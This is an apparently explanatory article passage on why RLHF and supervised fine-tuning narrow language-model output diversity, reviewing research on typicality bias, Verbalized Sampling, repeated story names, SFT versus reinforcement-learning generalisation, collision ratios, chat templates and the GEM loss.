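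Stopping training early can preserve some variety, but Xiao and colleagues object that training still moves the model toward a biased target. A lasting remedy has to change that target. Soft Preference Learning does this by weighting entropy separately, while a correction called MARA raises the reward for good answers to which the reference model assigns low probability.

The target only partly explains the narrowing. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of betas and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which was the more likely output before training. Since the rewards were equal, the target should have kept the original odds. Unless those odds were already extreme, most runs narrowed the outputs well beyond their target.

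Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. They study a simplified model that learns a separate score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Under pure reward maximisation, the odds between answers a and b change at the rate

d/dt log( p(a) ÷ p(b) ) = p(a) A(a) − p(b) A(b)

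where A is the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the model's current average. If a and b are equally good but a is likelier, a gains faster, which increases its advantage further. In a test on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on just one of them, despite an entropy bonus meant to encourage exploration.

A KL penalty opposes this drift. Without one, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stages, every mixture of equally rewarded answers has the same average reward, so the objective has no unique optimum. Which answers the model keeps producing then depends on the course of training.

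### Do raters prefer typical text?

So far, the rewards have stood for what raters think of the answers. But raters may prefer familiar text for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge easily processed statements as truer and better. Their model of the reward is

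r(y) = true quality(y) + alpha × log ref(y)

plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Alpha measures the strength of the bias, and the reference model's probability serves as a measure of how typical a text is. Substituting this reward into the target formula gives

target(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + alpha/beta) × exp( true quality(y) ÷ beta )

Equally good answers no longer keep the odds they had under the reference model. If alpha equals beta, the exponent is 2, so an answer that was fifteen times as likely as an equally good one becomes 225 times as likely. Because the bias favors the more common of two equally good answers, it matters most in tasks with many such answers, such as writing jokes and stories.

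One test for the bias used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, checking whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of alpha were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models, both clearly above zero. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

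This is good evidence of a correlation, but it does not isolate a preference for familiar text. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and organisation, and a base model may well assign a higher probability to the better-written one. GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the four additional datasets. The estimated alphas also can't be used directly in the formula, because the team fitted them to average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

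Language models now supply many preference labels, so their biases matter too. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through post-training, testing them as both writers and judges of stories. The models' stories became more predictable. Their surprisal per token, measured by a model from the other family, fell by 7 to 9% in one family and 24 to 25% in the other. When judging stories, the models showed no detectable shift towards predictable ones, although with only ten prompts the experiment could have missed a shift of up to about 5 points. Post-training can apparently make a model's writing more predictable without making the model favour predictable stories as a judge. The experiment did not test human raters, so it cannot rule out typicality bias in them.

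### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose Verbalized Sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The user prompts the model for several answers and their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. A collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt, but the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set.

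One example in the Verbalized Sampling paper is a request for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". With an ordinary prompt, three stories all opened with a woman called Elara vanishing and her side of the bed left cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

The method increased the diversity of poems, stories and jokes, measured with embeddings, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. After DPO, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model prompted this way kept about 67% of its base model's diversity on a poetry task, compared with 24% with ordinary prompting. The model therefore still had much of its variety, even though repeated sampling no longer produced it.

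*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds the same contrast. When prompts called for a uniform choice among options, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. In some cases the gap in log-odds between the top options exceeded 14 (more than a million to one), too large for any permitted temperature setting to undo.

The contribution of the stated probabilities is less clear. When people rated the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, a plain request for a list 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01. For poems, however, most of the gain came from the full method (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39). Asking for many answers at once seems to increase variety by itself. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that a single prompt requesting all the answers gave a more varied set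 than prompts requesting one or two at a time.

The method also uses more computation than asking for one answer. Smaller models gain less diversity from it, and the quality of their output can fall. The method doesn't change the model itself, so a user who asks for one story in the ordinary way still gets the typical one.

### Elias in the lighthouse

The name Elara recurs in stories from more than one model. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI write 20,000 stories in response to five minimal prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. These words included the names Elias, Mara and Elara and professions such as clockmaker and librarian. More than half of the stories had a lighthouse. The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often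 as in a collection of contemporary novels.

Hamilton and Mimno then searched the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models whose data is public. The eleven words were rare in its web text. In its post-training data, the share of stories containing at least one of them rose with each stage, from 3.0% in SFT to 8.0% in DPO and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno regard preference data as a likely source of this concentration, but they say that frequency alone can't explain how a few per cent of the training stories came to dominate the output.

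Under the odds formula, going from 3% to 88.3% would take only a small preference among raters. The change multiplies the odds by about 244, which requires a reward gap of 0.55 when beta is 0.1. That gap corresponds to raters choosing the lighthouse kind of story in about 63% of comparisons, but nobody has shown that raters have this preference. Hamilton and Mimno examined only the accepted story in each preference pair, so they could not tell whether the eleven words were rarer in the rejected stories. Many of the training stories were fan fiction or adult material, and a model asked simply for "a story" may draw on a much smaller set of generic examples. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, which would leave Elias as a safe choice, but they did not test this.

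Models still tend to repeat themselves when their favourite words are banned. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which covers 44,782 stories by 20 models, found that banning overused names only made models concentrate on other names. Drawing names from outside the model removed most of the name repetition, but the plots still converged.

### When narrowing is the aim

Developers want some of the narrowing that RLHF causes, because it makes a base model's rambling or irrelevant replies very rare. In the earlier example with verifiable rewards, the same exponential term that preserved an imbalance between correct solutions also cut errors from 68% to about 0.01%.

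Unusual text is also often bad. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier findings that a higher temperature increases incoherence more than novelty. When they tried to make one model's stories less predictable, they broke too many to make a clean comparison.

Even the 80/20 result can be desirable. If one answer really is better and each rater has an 80% chance of noticing, the dissenting 20% are mistakes, and a model that reproduced them would be wrong one time in five. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own training data, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time and much of the disagreement was probably random error. Favouring the majority removes such noise, which may be why their method worked best at a setting between standard training and proportional representation.

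Removing errors explains only part of the loss of diversity, because the Olmo 3 models' correct answers also became less varied. A preference label does not record whether a rater who disagreed with the majority made a mistake or had different taste. RLHF normally uses one beta for the whole training run, so it amplifies the majority's preferences about poems as strongly as its preferences about answers to arithmetic problems.

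## How helpful supervised fine-tuning alone can make a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no reward, so it can't turn reward gaps into large differences in probability. If SFT made models as helpful as RLHF does, developers wouldn't need RLHF. Training on good examples makes a model much more helpful with everyday requests. But many example answers now come from models already trained with reinforcement learning, so a model trained on them indirectly picks up some of RLHF's effects.

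### One token at a time

For a prompt x and an example answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the SFT loss is

loss = −Σ log p( yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ )

where the sum runs over the answer's tokens. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all examples. Suppose a contractor's explanation of the Moon landing begins "People flew to", and the model gives those three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their losses are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.11, so the example mostly teaches the model to open with "People". The model predicts each word from the contractor's earlier words rather than its own, so it never practises recovering from a bad start.

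The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so making "People" more likely makes "Astronauts" less likely. Examples from other contractors that open with "Astronauts" have the opposite effect, and the loss is lowest when the model uses each opening as often as the contractors do. SFT therefore trains the model to match the distribution of the examples. If 60% of contractors start with the rocket and 40% with the footprints, a perfectly trained model uses the two openings in the same proportions. RLHF with a beta of 0.1 turns a 60/40 split among raters into about 98/2. SFT can still narrow a model in practice, partly because most datasets contain only one answer per prompt.

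### Where the examples come from

Developers can pay people to write example answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. They can also add written instructions to existing datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering, as in the FLAN and T0 collections. The cheapest option is usually to have a stronger model write the answers, which is how Alpaca got its 52,000.

Ouyang and colleagues compared demonstrations with existing language tasks converted into instructions by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two converted collections, FLAN and T0. Labellers rated both models about as highly as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. They preferred the FLAN model to one trained on 13,000 demonstrations only 30% of the time, and the T0 model only 27% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the collections favouring tasks that are easy to score automatically,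 such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted.

RLHF added a further large gain. InstructGPT's answers beat those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time. But this gain came from an extra training stage that also used extra data. Labellers ranked answers to 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts. Nobody tested what OpenAI could have achieved by spending the same labelling budget on demonstrations. The SFT model had also already benefited from preferences, because the team used the reward model's scores to choose which version to keep.

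### A thousand examples

A year later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a model could perform after fine-tuning on a small, carefully built dataset. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. Of these, 400 were highly rated answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 were how-to articles, 150 were stories from Reddit, and 50 were converted from a collection of tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They chose varied prompts but kept the style of the answers uniform.

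Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. LIMA did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 answers.

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models, so LIMA's lead does not show that SFT is the better method. The evaluation was also limited because most test prompts resembled training examples in format. On 20 prompts that did not, the researchers rated 45% of LIMA's answers excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in a random sample of 50 test prompts.

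Further experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model showed that the quality of the training data mattered more than the quantity. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale, but training on up to sixteen times as many filtered examples did not improve it. A few examples of a missing skill could also make a large difference. LIMA's training data originally contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test chats. After the team added 30 sample dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46 turns.

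### Three examples and no training

Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a post-trained Llama 2 model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token, and checked how the base model ranked each of those tokens in the same context. The base model ranked 77.7% of them first and 92.2% in its top three. Most of the rest were stylistic or cautionary words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer.

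This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The base model was always continuing text that the trained model had started, and a few early words can determine the rest of an answer. The ranking also doesn't show changes in variety. If the top-ranked token's probability rose from 40% to 99%, its rank would stay the same, but the model would almost never choose an alternative.

If base and fine-tuned models differ mostly in style, a prompt might supply that style. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, which consists of general instructions and three sample questions with polished answers. OpenAI models scored the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official SFT version. The base Llama 2 70B averaged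 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its RLHF version. The weaker Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, which was below its RLHF version's 4.47 but far above the 2.90 it scored with a bare template.

The method did less well in a broader test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. In all nine comparisons, the official post-trained model had a higher average score than its base model with URIAL. The gap was large for the strongest models. GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the released GPT-4 scored about 9 on both. Second-turn scores were low partly because the prompt contained no follow-up questions. Adding them raised one Llama model's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44.

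Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0 with a penalty on repeated words, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first turns without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. At a temperature of 1, its answers got worse even with URIAL, while the post-trained version did well at every setting. A prompted base model therefore doesn't easily provide both helpfulness and variety, because it is most reliable when there is little randomness in sampling.

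Base models are also sensitive to the wording of a prompt. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) asked models to choose between set options. Replacing the prompt's structured ending with a plain one cut the probability that base models gave to those options from about 90% to under 10%. Adding examples to the prompt does not always bring base models level with instruction-tuned ones. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) put 32 labelled examples in the prompt of a task about detecting illicit advertising, and instruction-tuned models still outperformed their base versions.

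With small datasets, though, prompting can match fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues compared the two using the same examples, and Mistral's first-turn scores were almost identical up to about 50 examples. Llama 3.1 8B did better with prompting when there were few examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt. Fine-tuning was clearly better on second turns, even though its examples contained no follow-up questions.

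### Whether tuning adds abilities

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point to tasks where more training continues to help. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned the same base model on either 1,000 LIMA-style examples or 1,000 examples of a single task. The task-specific examples gave far better results on school mathematics and multi-step questions. According to *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), earlier work found that a model's style stops improving after as few as 100 examples, while its reasoning improves with more data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave a base model only the superficial part of what post-training had taught another version of it. This made the base model safe and polite, but it still trailed that version on mathematics and factual questions.

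Part of the disagreement is about what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the original statement of the hypothesis doesn't define them. If having an ability means a few examples can bring it out fully, the critics' results count against the hypothesis. The paper instead proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that gets strong performance out of a model. By that measure, post-training mostly makes existing performance much easier to reach. This is compatible with both sets of experiments, since an ability can be present in a base model and still take thousands of examples to use reliably.

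The hypothesis holds up fairly well for everyday helpfulness. A base model that can already explain the Moon landing needs few examples to learn to do so when asked. A few examples are less likely to be enough for difficult mathematics or programming, and Lin, Ravichander and colleagues themselves expected those tasks to need training.

### What preferences add

Preference training can correct mistakes that never appear in demonstrations. If a model tends to start an answer well and then drift off topic into the theory of gravity, no contractor's answer will contain that drift, so SFT never trains against it. In RLHF the model writes the answers itself, and the reward model can give a low score to one that drifts. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports a weakness of this sort in its model, which usually answered well but could produce a poor answer on an unlucky sample.

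A preference pair also identifies a bad answer. SFT lowers the probability of everything the contractor didn't write, including equally good explanations, and can't mark one alternative as worse than another. If the labeller rejected the answer about gravity, training on that pair teaches the model to avoid that answer specifically.

Judging answers is also easier than writing them. Zhou and colleagues found it hard to scale up their dataset because good examples took so much mental effort to write. A labeller who only ranks answers may recognise a better explanation than they could have written, whereas a model trained on demonstrations alone is trained to imitate what the labeller wrote.

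*What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) describes a limitation of learning from the model's own answers. The model gets almost no feedback on the kinds of answers it almost never produces. Demonstrations can introduce behaviour the model would not have found by itself, which is one reason to do SFT first.

### The dispute over generalisation

Another argument for going beyond SFT is that the model does well on tasks like its training examples but badly on others. Kirk and co-authors (2023) found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to unfamiliar prompts. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a navigation task and a card game in which the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the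 commands changed from compass directions to "left" and "right".

With the new card values, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In the text version of the navigation task, accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with SFT. Reinforcement learning still needed an initial round of SFT to stabilize the model's output format. Others have since found an advantage for reinforcement learning in more practical work, including legal translation in *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026).

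Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute SFT's poor generalization to the training prompts. They tested the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. When every training prompt named the moves up, down, left and right, two SFT models solved 92% and 98% of ordinary puzzles but none in which the prompt gave the moves new names. The researchers then showed the models the new names but continued to accept only the old ones, and success rose to at least 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training.

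Giving the moves random names in each training example solved this problem, with success rates of 84 to 92% on new names. It did not help with larger puzzles, for which the models also needed examples with written-out reasoning. With both changes, SFT did better than reinforcement learning on every Sokoban test and nearly every card test. The comparison may understate what reinforcement learning can do, since one of the two models trained with it solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles. The reasoning examples also came from a Qwen model that the team had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. The result with random names is cleaner evidence about SFT alone, because the solutions in that training data came from a search program.

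Training time also matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it scored 69% on the instruction-following test IFEval, up from the base model's 64%, and 63% on graduate-level science questions, up from 44%. An InternLM model given the same training scored slightly below its base model on IFEval, and weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions but not the reasoning. The training also made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

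Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, attribute SFT's weaker generalization to the source and amount of its training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did less well, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When the team gave SFT as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, it nearly matched reinforcement learning. It fully matched it when they added 98,000 wrong answers for the model to imitate, perhaps because many of these contained useful steps.

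The best training answers mostly came from the model's own family. Answers from the reinforcement-trained version of the same model worked better than answers from a larger Qwen model, and a 90/10 mixture of the two beat reinforcement learning. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) similarly rewrites example answers to be closer to what the model would produce. Hou and colleagues also found that larger datasets included more of the rare ways to solve a problem, and that models trained on them used those methods more often on new tasks. Varied examples may therefore help a model generalise as well as keep its answers diverse.

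Some of the differences in that experiment may reflect answer format more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2% and one SFT model 1.1%, although random guessing would give about 10%. Scores that low suggest that the scoring program often found no answer in the expected form.

These papers make a good case that SFT's failures come largely from fixed prompts, short training and too few answers per problem. But nearly all the evidence comes from puzzles, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. Lin, Sang and colleagues caution that their result may not carry over to creative or open-ended writing, where mode collapse matters most.

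### Learning from a model that has had RLHF

Models described as trained with "SFT alone" often learn from the outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning. Alpaca's answers came from an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Ren and colleagues used solutions by Qwen3-32B, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. In the two papers defending SFT, the most successful examples came from models that the researchers had themselves trained with reinforcement learning. Even URIAL, which involves no training, takes its general instructions from Llama 2's RLHF version and models its sample answers on ChatGPT's style.

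LIMA is closer to a real test of SFT without RLHF, because people wrote its example answers and its base model dates from early 2023. That test is harder to repeat with newer base models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that one can't rule out that models such as Llama and Mistral were pretrained on other language models' output. A base model that seems to need only a few examples may already have been trained on many chatbot answers.

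Training on another model's answers can also pass on mode collapse. SFT trains a model to match the distribution of its examples, so if a teacher model opens 90 out of 100 explanations of the Moon with the same sentence, a student that copies it perfectly will too. The student inherits the preferences that narrowed the teacher's answers, even if it was never trained on rewards or preference pairs itself. More examples from the same teacher only make the copy more accurate, and the SFT loss doesn't reveal the problem because repetitive answers are easier to predict.

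## When supervised fine-tuning keeps diversity and when it loses it

SFT passes on a narrow teacher's habits, but it can also narrow a model when the examples themselves are varied. This is surprising, because the SFT loss, usually called cross-entropy, is lowest when the model matches its examples. Averaged over enough examples, the loss equals

entropy of the examples + KL(examples, model)

Training can reduce only the second term.

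If 60% of the contractors' answers open with the rocket and 40% with the footprints, a model with the same split has an average loss of 0.67. A model that opens with the rocket 99% of the time has an average loss of 1.85, because each footprints example has a loss of −log 0.01, or about 4.6. Dropping an answer that the examples contain therefore raises the loss sharply.

In practice, SFT usually reduces variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models on Alpaca's instructions. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and phrases between answers to the same prompt from 0 to 100. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral base model, the score rose from 11 to 23 on story prompts and from 13 to 45 on short instructions. An AI judge's quality rating for the stories also rose, from 3.9 to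 4.8 out of 5. Answers became more alike in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was a Qwen model that had already been through post-training and kept producing reasoning before its stories.

### One answer per prompt

The 60/40 calculation assumes many answers to each prompt, but most datasets contain only one. If the only explanation of the Moon landing in the data opens with the rocket, the training loss is lowest when the model always opens with the rocket. Each further pass over the data moves the model closer to doing so.

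Skobelev and colleagues, whose collision ratio compares how often a model repeats itself with how often people repeat one another, work out the effect for a very simple model. This model just stores the frequencies of the answers it has seen. If the population has N effective answers to a prompt and the data contains n of them, drawn at random, then

expected collision ratio = 1 + (N − 1) ÷ n

If people give ten answers equally often and the model trains on a single example, the ratio is 10, because the model learns only one of the ten. The ratio falls to 1.9 with ten examples and 1.09 with a hundred. Small samples contain some answers too often by chance, and the model reproduces that imbalance in its responses.

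Training on one answer per prompt need not cause total collapse, because a neural network also learns from similar prompts. For example, it can learn several ways to begin explaining one historical event from explanations of others. But small errors compound over a long answer. In a simplified calculation by Skobelev and colleagues, if two answers are about 10% too likely to match at each of fifty choices, the complete answers are 112 times as likely to match as they should be.

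Adding prompts does not do much to preserve diversity if the same few teachers answer them all. In Olmo 3, SFT on two teachers' answers reduced diversity by 62% from the base model, compared with 38% for data from more sources.

### Learning a population's answers

If too few answers per prompt cause the problem, more of them should fix it. Skobelev and colleagues tested this, starting with an analysis of why the collision ratio for a single next token differs from 1. Let C be the target's collision probability. Then

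expected collision ratio = 1 + ( variance + squared bias + alignment ) ÷ C

If the same model were trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, the variance would measure how much the learned probabilities differ from run to run, and the bias would be the difference between their average and the target. Neither variance nor squared bias can be negative, so they can only make the model more repetitive. The alignment term is twice the sum, over all tokens, of each token's target probability times its bias. It is positive when the average model gives too much probability to tokens that are common in the target, and negative when it gives them too little.

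Suppose people are evenly split in the example of the model that compares time to a river or a thief. If half the training runs produce a 70/30 split and half a 30/70 split, the average is exactly right, but each model has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.5, a ratio of 1.16. Now suppose people are split 90/10 and the model is still at 50/50. The squared bias is 0.32 and the alignment term is −0.64, which lowers the ratio to 0.61. The model is then more varied than the people, which the researchers call over-dispersion. Limited data can therefore make a model either less varied or more varied than people.

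They also prove a limit on the size of the error:

| C(model) − C(target) | ≤ √KL(target, model)

This KL divergence is the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. If it is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. The proof compares pairs of answers, since a collision is a match between two answers. When the model is close to the target, pairs drawn from each have similar distributions, so their chances of matching are similar.

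The bound is weak for long answers because the divergence adds up over tokens. Collision probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so for a 300-token answer the bound is useful only if the average divergence per token is below 1/300.

In one experiment, the team created two languages with known probabilities and trained 10,000 small models on each, 100 at every dataset size. For the first language, the models started from random weights. They were more varied than the language when data was scarcest and less varied at most larger sizes. For the second, the team first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens. After training on 500 sequences, these models had a collision ratio of about 4.5, mainly because separate runs had learned very different probabilities. In both languages, more data brought the ratio closer to 1.

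Another experiment used three large opinion surveys, two from the United States and one from many countries. The prompt described a person's age, sex, education and so on, then asked a survey question with lettered options. The median ratio started well above 1 for three of the four models. Beyond about 3,000 training answers, it stayed within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey, and with all the data it was between 0.99 and 1.02.

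Fine-tuning on small datasets sometimes made results worse. One Qwen model's ratio on the General Social Survey was 0.99 before fine-tuning, rose as high as 2.22 with a small amount of data, and came back down with more.

A model with a ratio of 1 has the right amount of variety but could still favour the wrong answers. The team also measured how much probability would have to move between options to reproduce the human answers. The median fell from 32–76% before training to 6–11% after it. The models also came close to the diversity of respondents whose answers they had not trained on, with median ratios of 1.01 to 1.05. However, they had trained on the same questions, so this is not evidence that they would match people on new ones.

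The last experiment used CodeNet, a collection of programs submitted to programming contests. The team fine-tuned the models on accepted Python solutions and had them write 32 programs for each of 2,647 problems. To compare two programs, they converted each into a tree that shows its structure and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The most repetitive model's median ratio went from 1.64 to 0.97, and the most varied model's from 0.74 to 0.92. The comparison included only programs that were valid Python, whether or not they solved the problem. For one model, the share of outputs that were valid rose from 13.5% before fine-tuning to 89.7% afterwards.

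These experiments are strong evidence that cross-entropy does not cause collapse by itself. But the models were trained to match the answers a population gave, and nobody scored them for general helpfulness. A model that faithfully reproduced a population's explanations of the Moon landing would reproduce the bad ones too. Surveys and programming contests also supply hundreds of answers to the same question, which few instruction datasets do.

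### Chat templates

Even a varied dataset usually uses the same chat template for every example. The template is the set of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself reduces variety in *The Price of Format*. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with the usual template and as bare text, always at a temperature of 1. In one demonstration, they asked for a random news item 1,024 times. The bare request produced headlines about sport, health, politics and other subjects, while nearly all the headlines with the template were about science.

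Across nine tasks, models gave more varied answers to the bare prompt than to the prompt with the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. One of the models, Tulu 3 8B SFT, had SFT but no preference training, so the effect does not depend on RLHF or DPO. On a set of short stories, removing the template raised the average embedding distance between this model's answers from 0.39 to 0.56.

The team then removed the template piece by piece. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones made the answers only a little more varied. With plain words such as "User" and "Assistant", the answers were still less varied than with the bare request. With the full template, the model's next-token probabilities were more concentrated near the start of the answer, where one choice can determine the rest. Templates probably reduce variety because the model has learned to associate anything that looks like a chat with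 the style of its training examples.

The model's weights are the same with and without the template, so some of the lost variety is still available. But dropping the template can hurt performance. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one model with several formats, its results on school mathematics and on IFEval depended on using the same format in training and testing. The diversity comparison also did not measure quality, so some of the extra variety may come from answers that ignore the request.

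### GEM: a flatter target

Developers who can't collect more answers can change the loss instead. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed game-theoretic entropy maximisation (GEM). They argue that cross-entropy lowers the probability of every alternative to the example, including good ones, and keeps doing so until the model is certain of the example.

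Suppose the training example is "I like coffee", and after "I like" the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.4, "music" 0.3, "coffee" 0.2 and "rain" 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from a raw score for each token. One step of cross-entropy training changes the four scores in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, so the score for "tea" falls the most, even though "tea" is also a good ending.

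GEM makes a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, q, by raising each probability to the power 1/beta and rescaling. (This beta is separate from the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF.) With beta at 0.7, q is 0.46, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.06, and the scores change by −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. The rare alternative loses less than it does under cross-entropy. GEM's updates also shrink faster as the model learns. When "coffee" reaches 90% and a single alternative has the rest, cross-entropy raises the score of "coffee" by 0.10 per step, while GEM raises it by 0.04.

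Formally, GEM is a game in which the model f and the copy q have different objectives:

f minimises: average of log f(y) over answers y drawn from q − log f(example)

q maximises: average of log f(y) over answers y drawn from q + beta × entropy of q

The entropy term controls how many alternatives lose probability. When beta is 0, q contains only the model's likeliest token, so only that token loses probability, and training stops once the example's token is the likeliest. When beta is 1, q is the same as f and GEM becomes ordinary cross-entropy. The best q has an exact formula, so GEM needs no second network and trains at about the same speed as cross-entropy.

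With plenty of data, the game settles when q equals the distribution of the examples, which means that f is proportional to that distribution raised to the power beta. This is also the solution to minimising

KL(model, examples) − (1/beta − 1) × entropy of the model

If the training examples are split 90/10 between two answers, a perfectly trained GEM model with beta at 0.7 splits its outputs 82/18. GEM is designed to produce more variety than the data contains, rather than match it as cross-entropy does, on the assumption that the data is missing good answers.

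Adding an entropy bonus to the cross-entropy loss is simpler, but Li and colleagues found that it raised the probability of nonsense. One model trained that way inserted fragments of code and unrelated words into an answer about Atlantis.

Their main test fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 61,000 prompts with answers from GPT-4 and other models, in three passes:

| Test | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
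| Embedding diversity (base model: 14.2) | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Win rate against GPT-4, one answer | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Win rate against GPT-4, best of 32 answers | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| HumanEval programming, one try | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| HumanEval programming, pass@100 | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| School mathematics, most common of 16 answers | 67.3% | 69.5% |

GEM produced single answers about as good as cross-entropy's and made repeated sampling more useful. It also reduced forgetting. The average score across six general tests fell by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with cross-entropy. The evidence on diversity is weaker, since cross-entropy reduced it very little in this test. A reward model both picked the best of the 32 answers and judged the comparison with GPT-4, so people might not see the same gain from repeated sampling.

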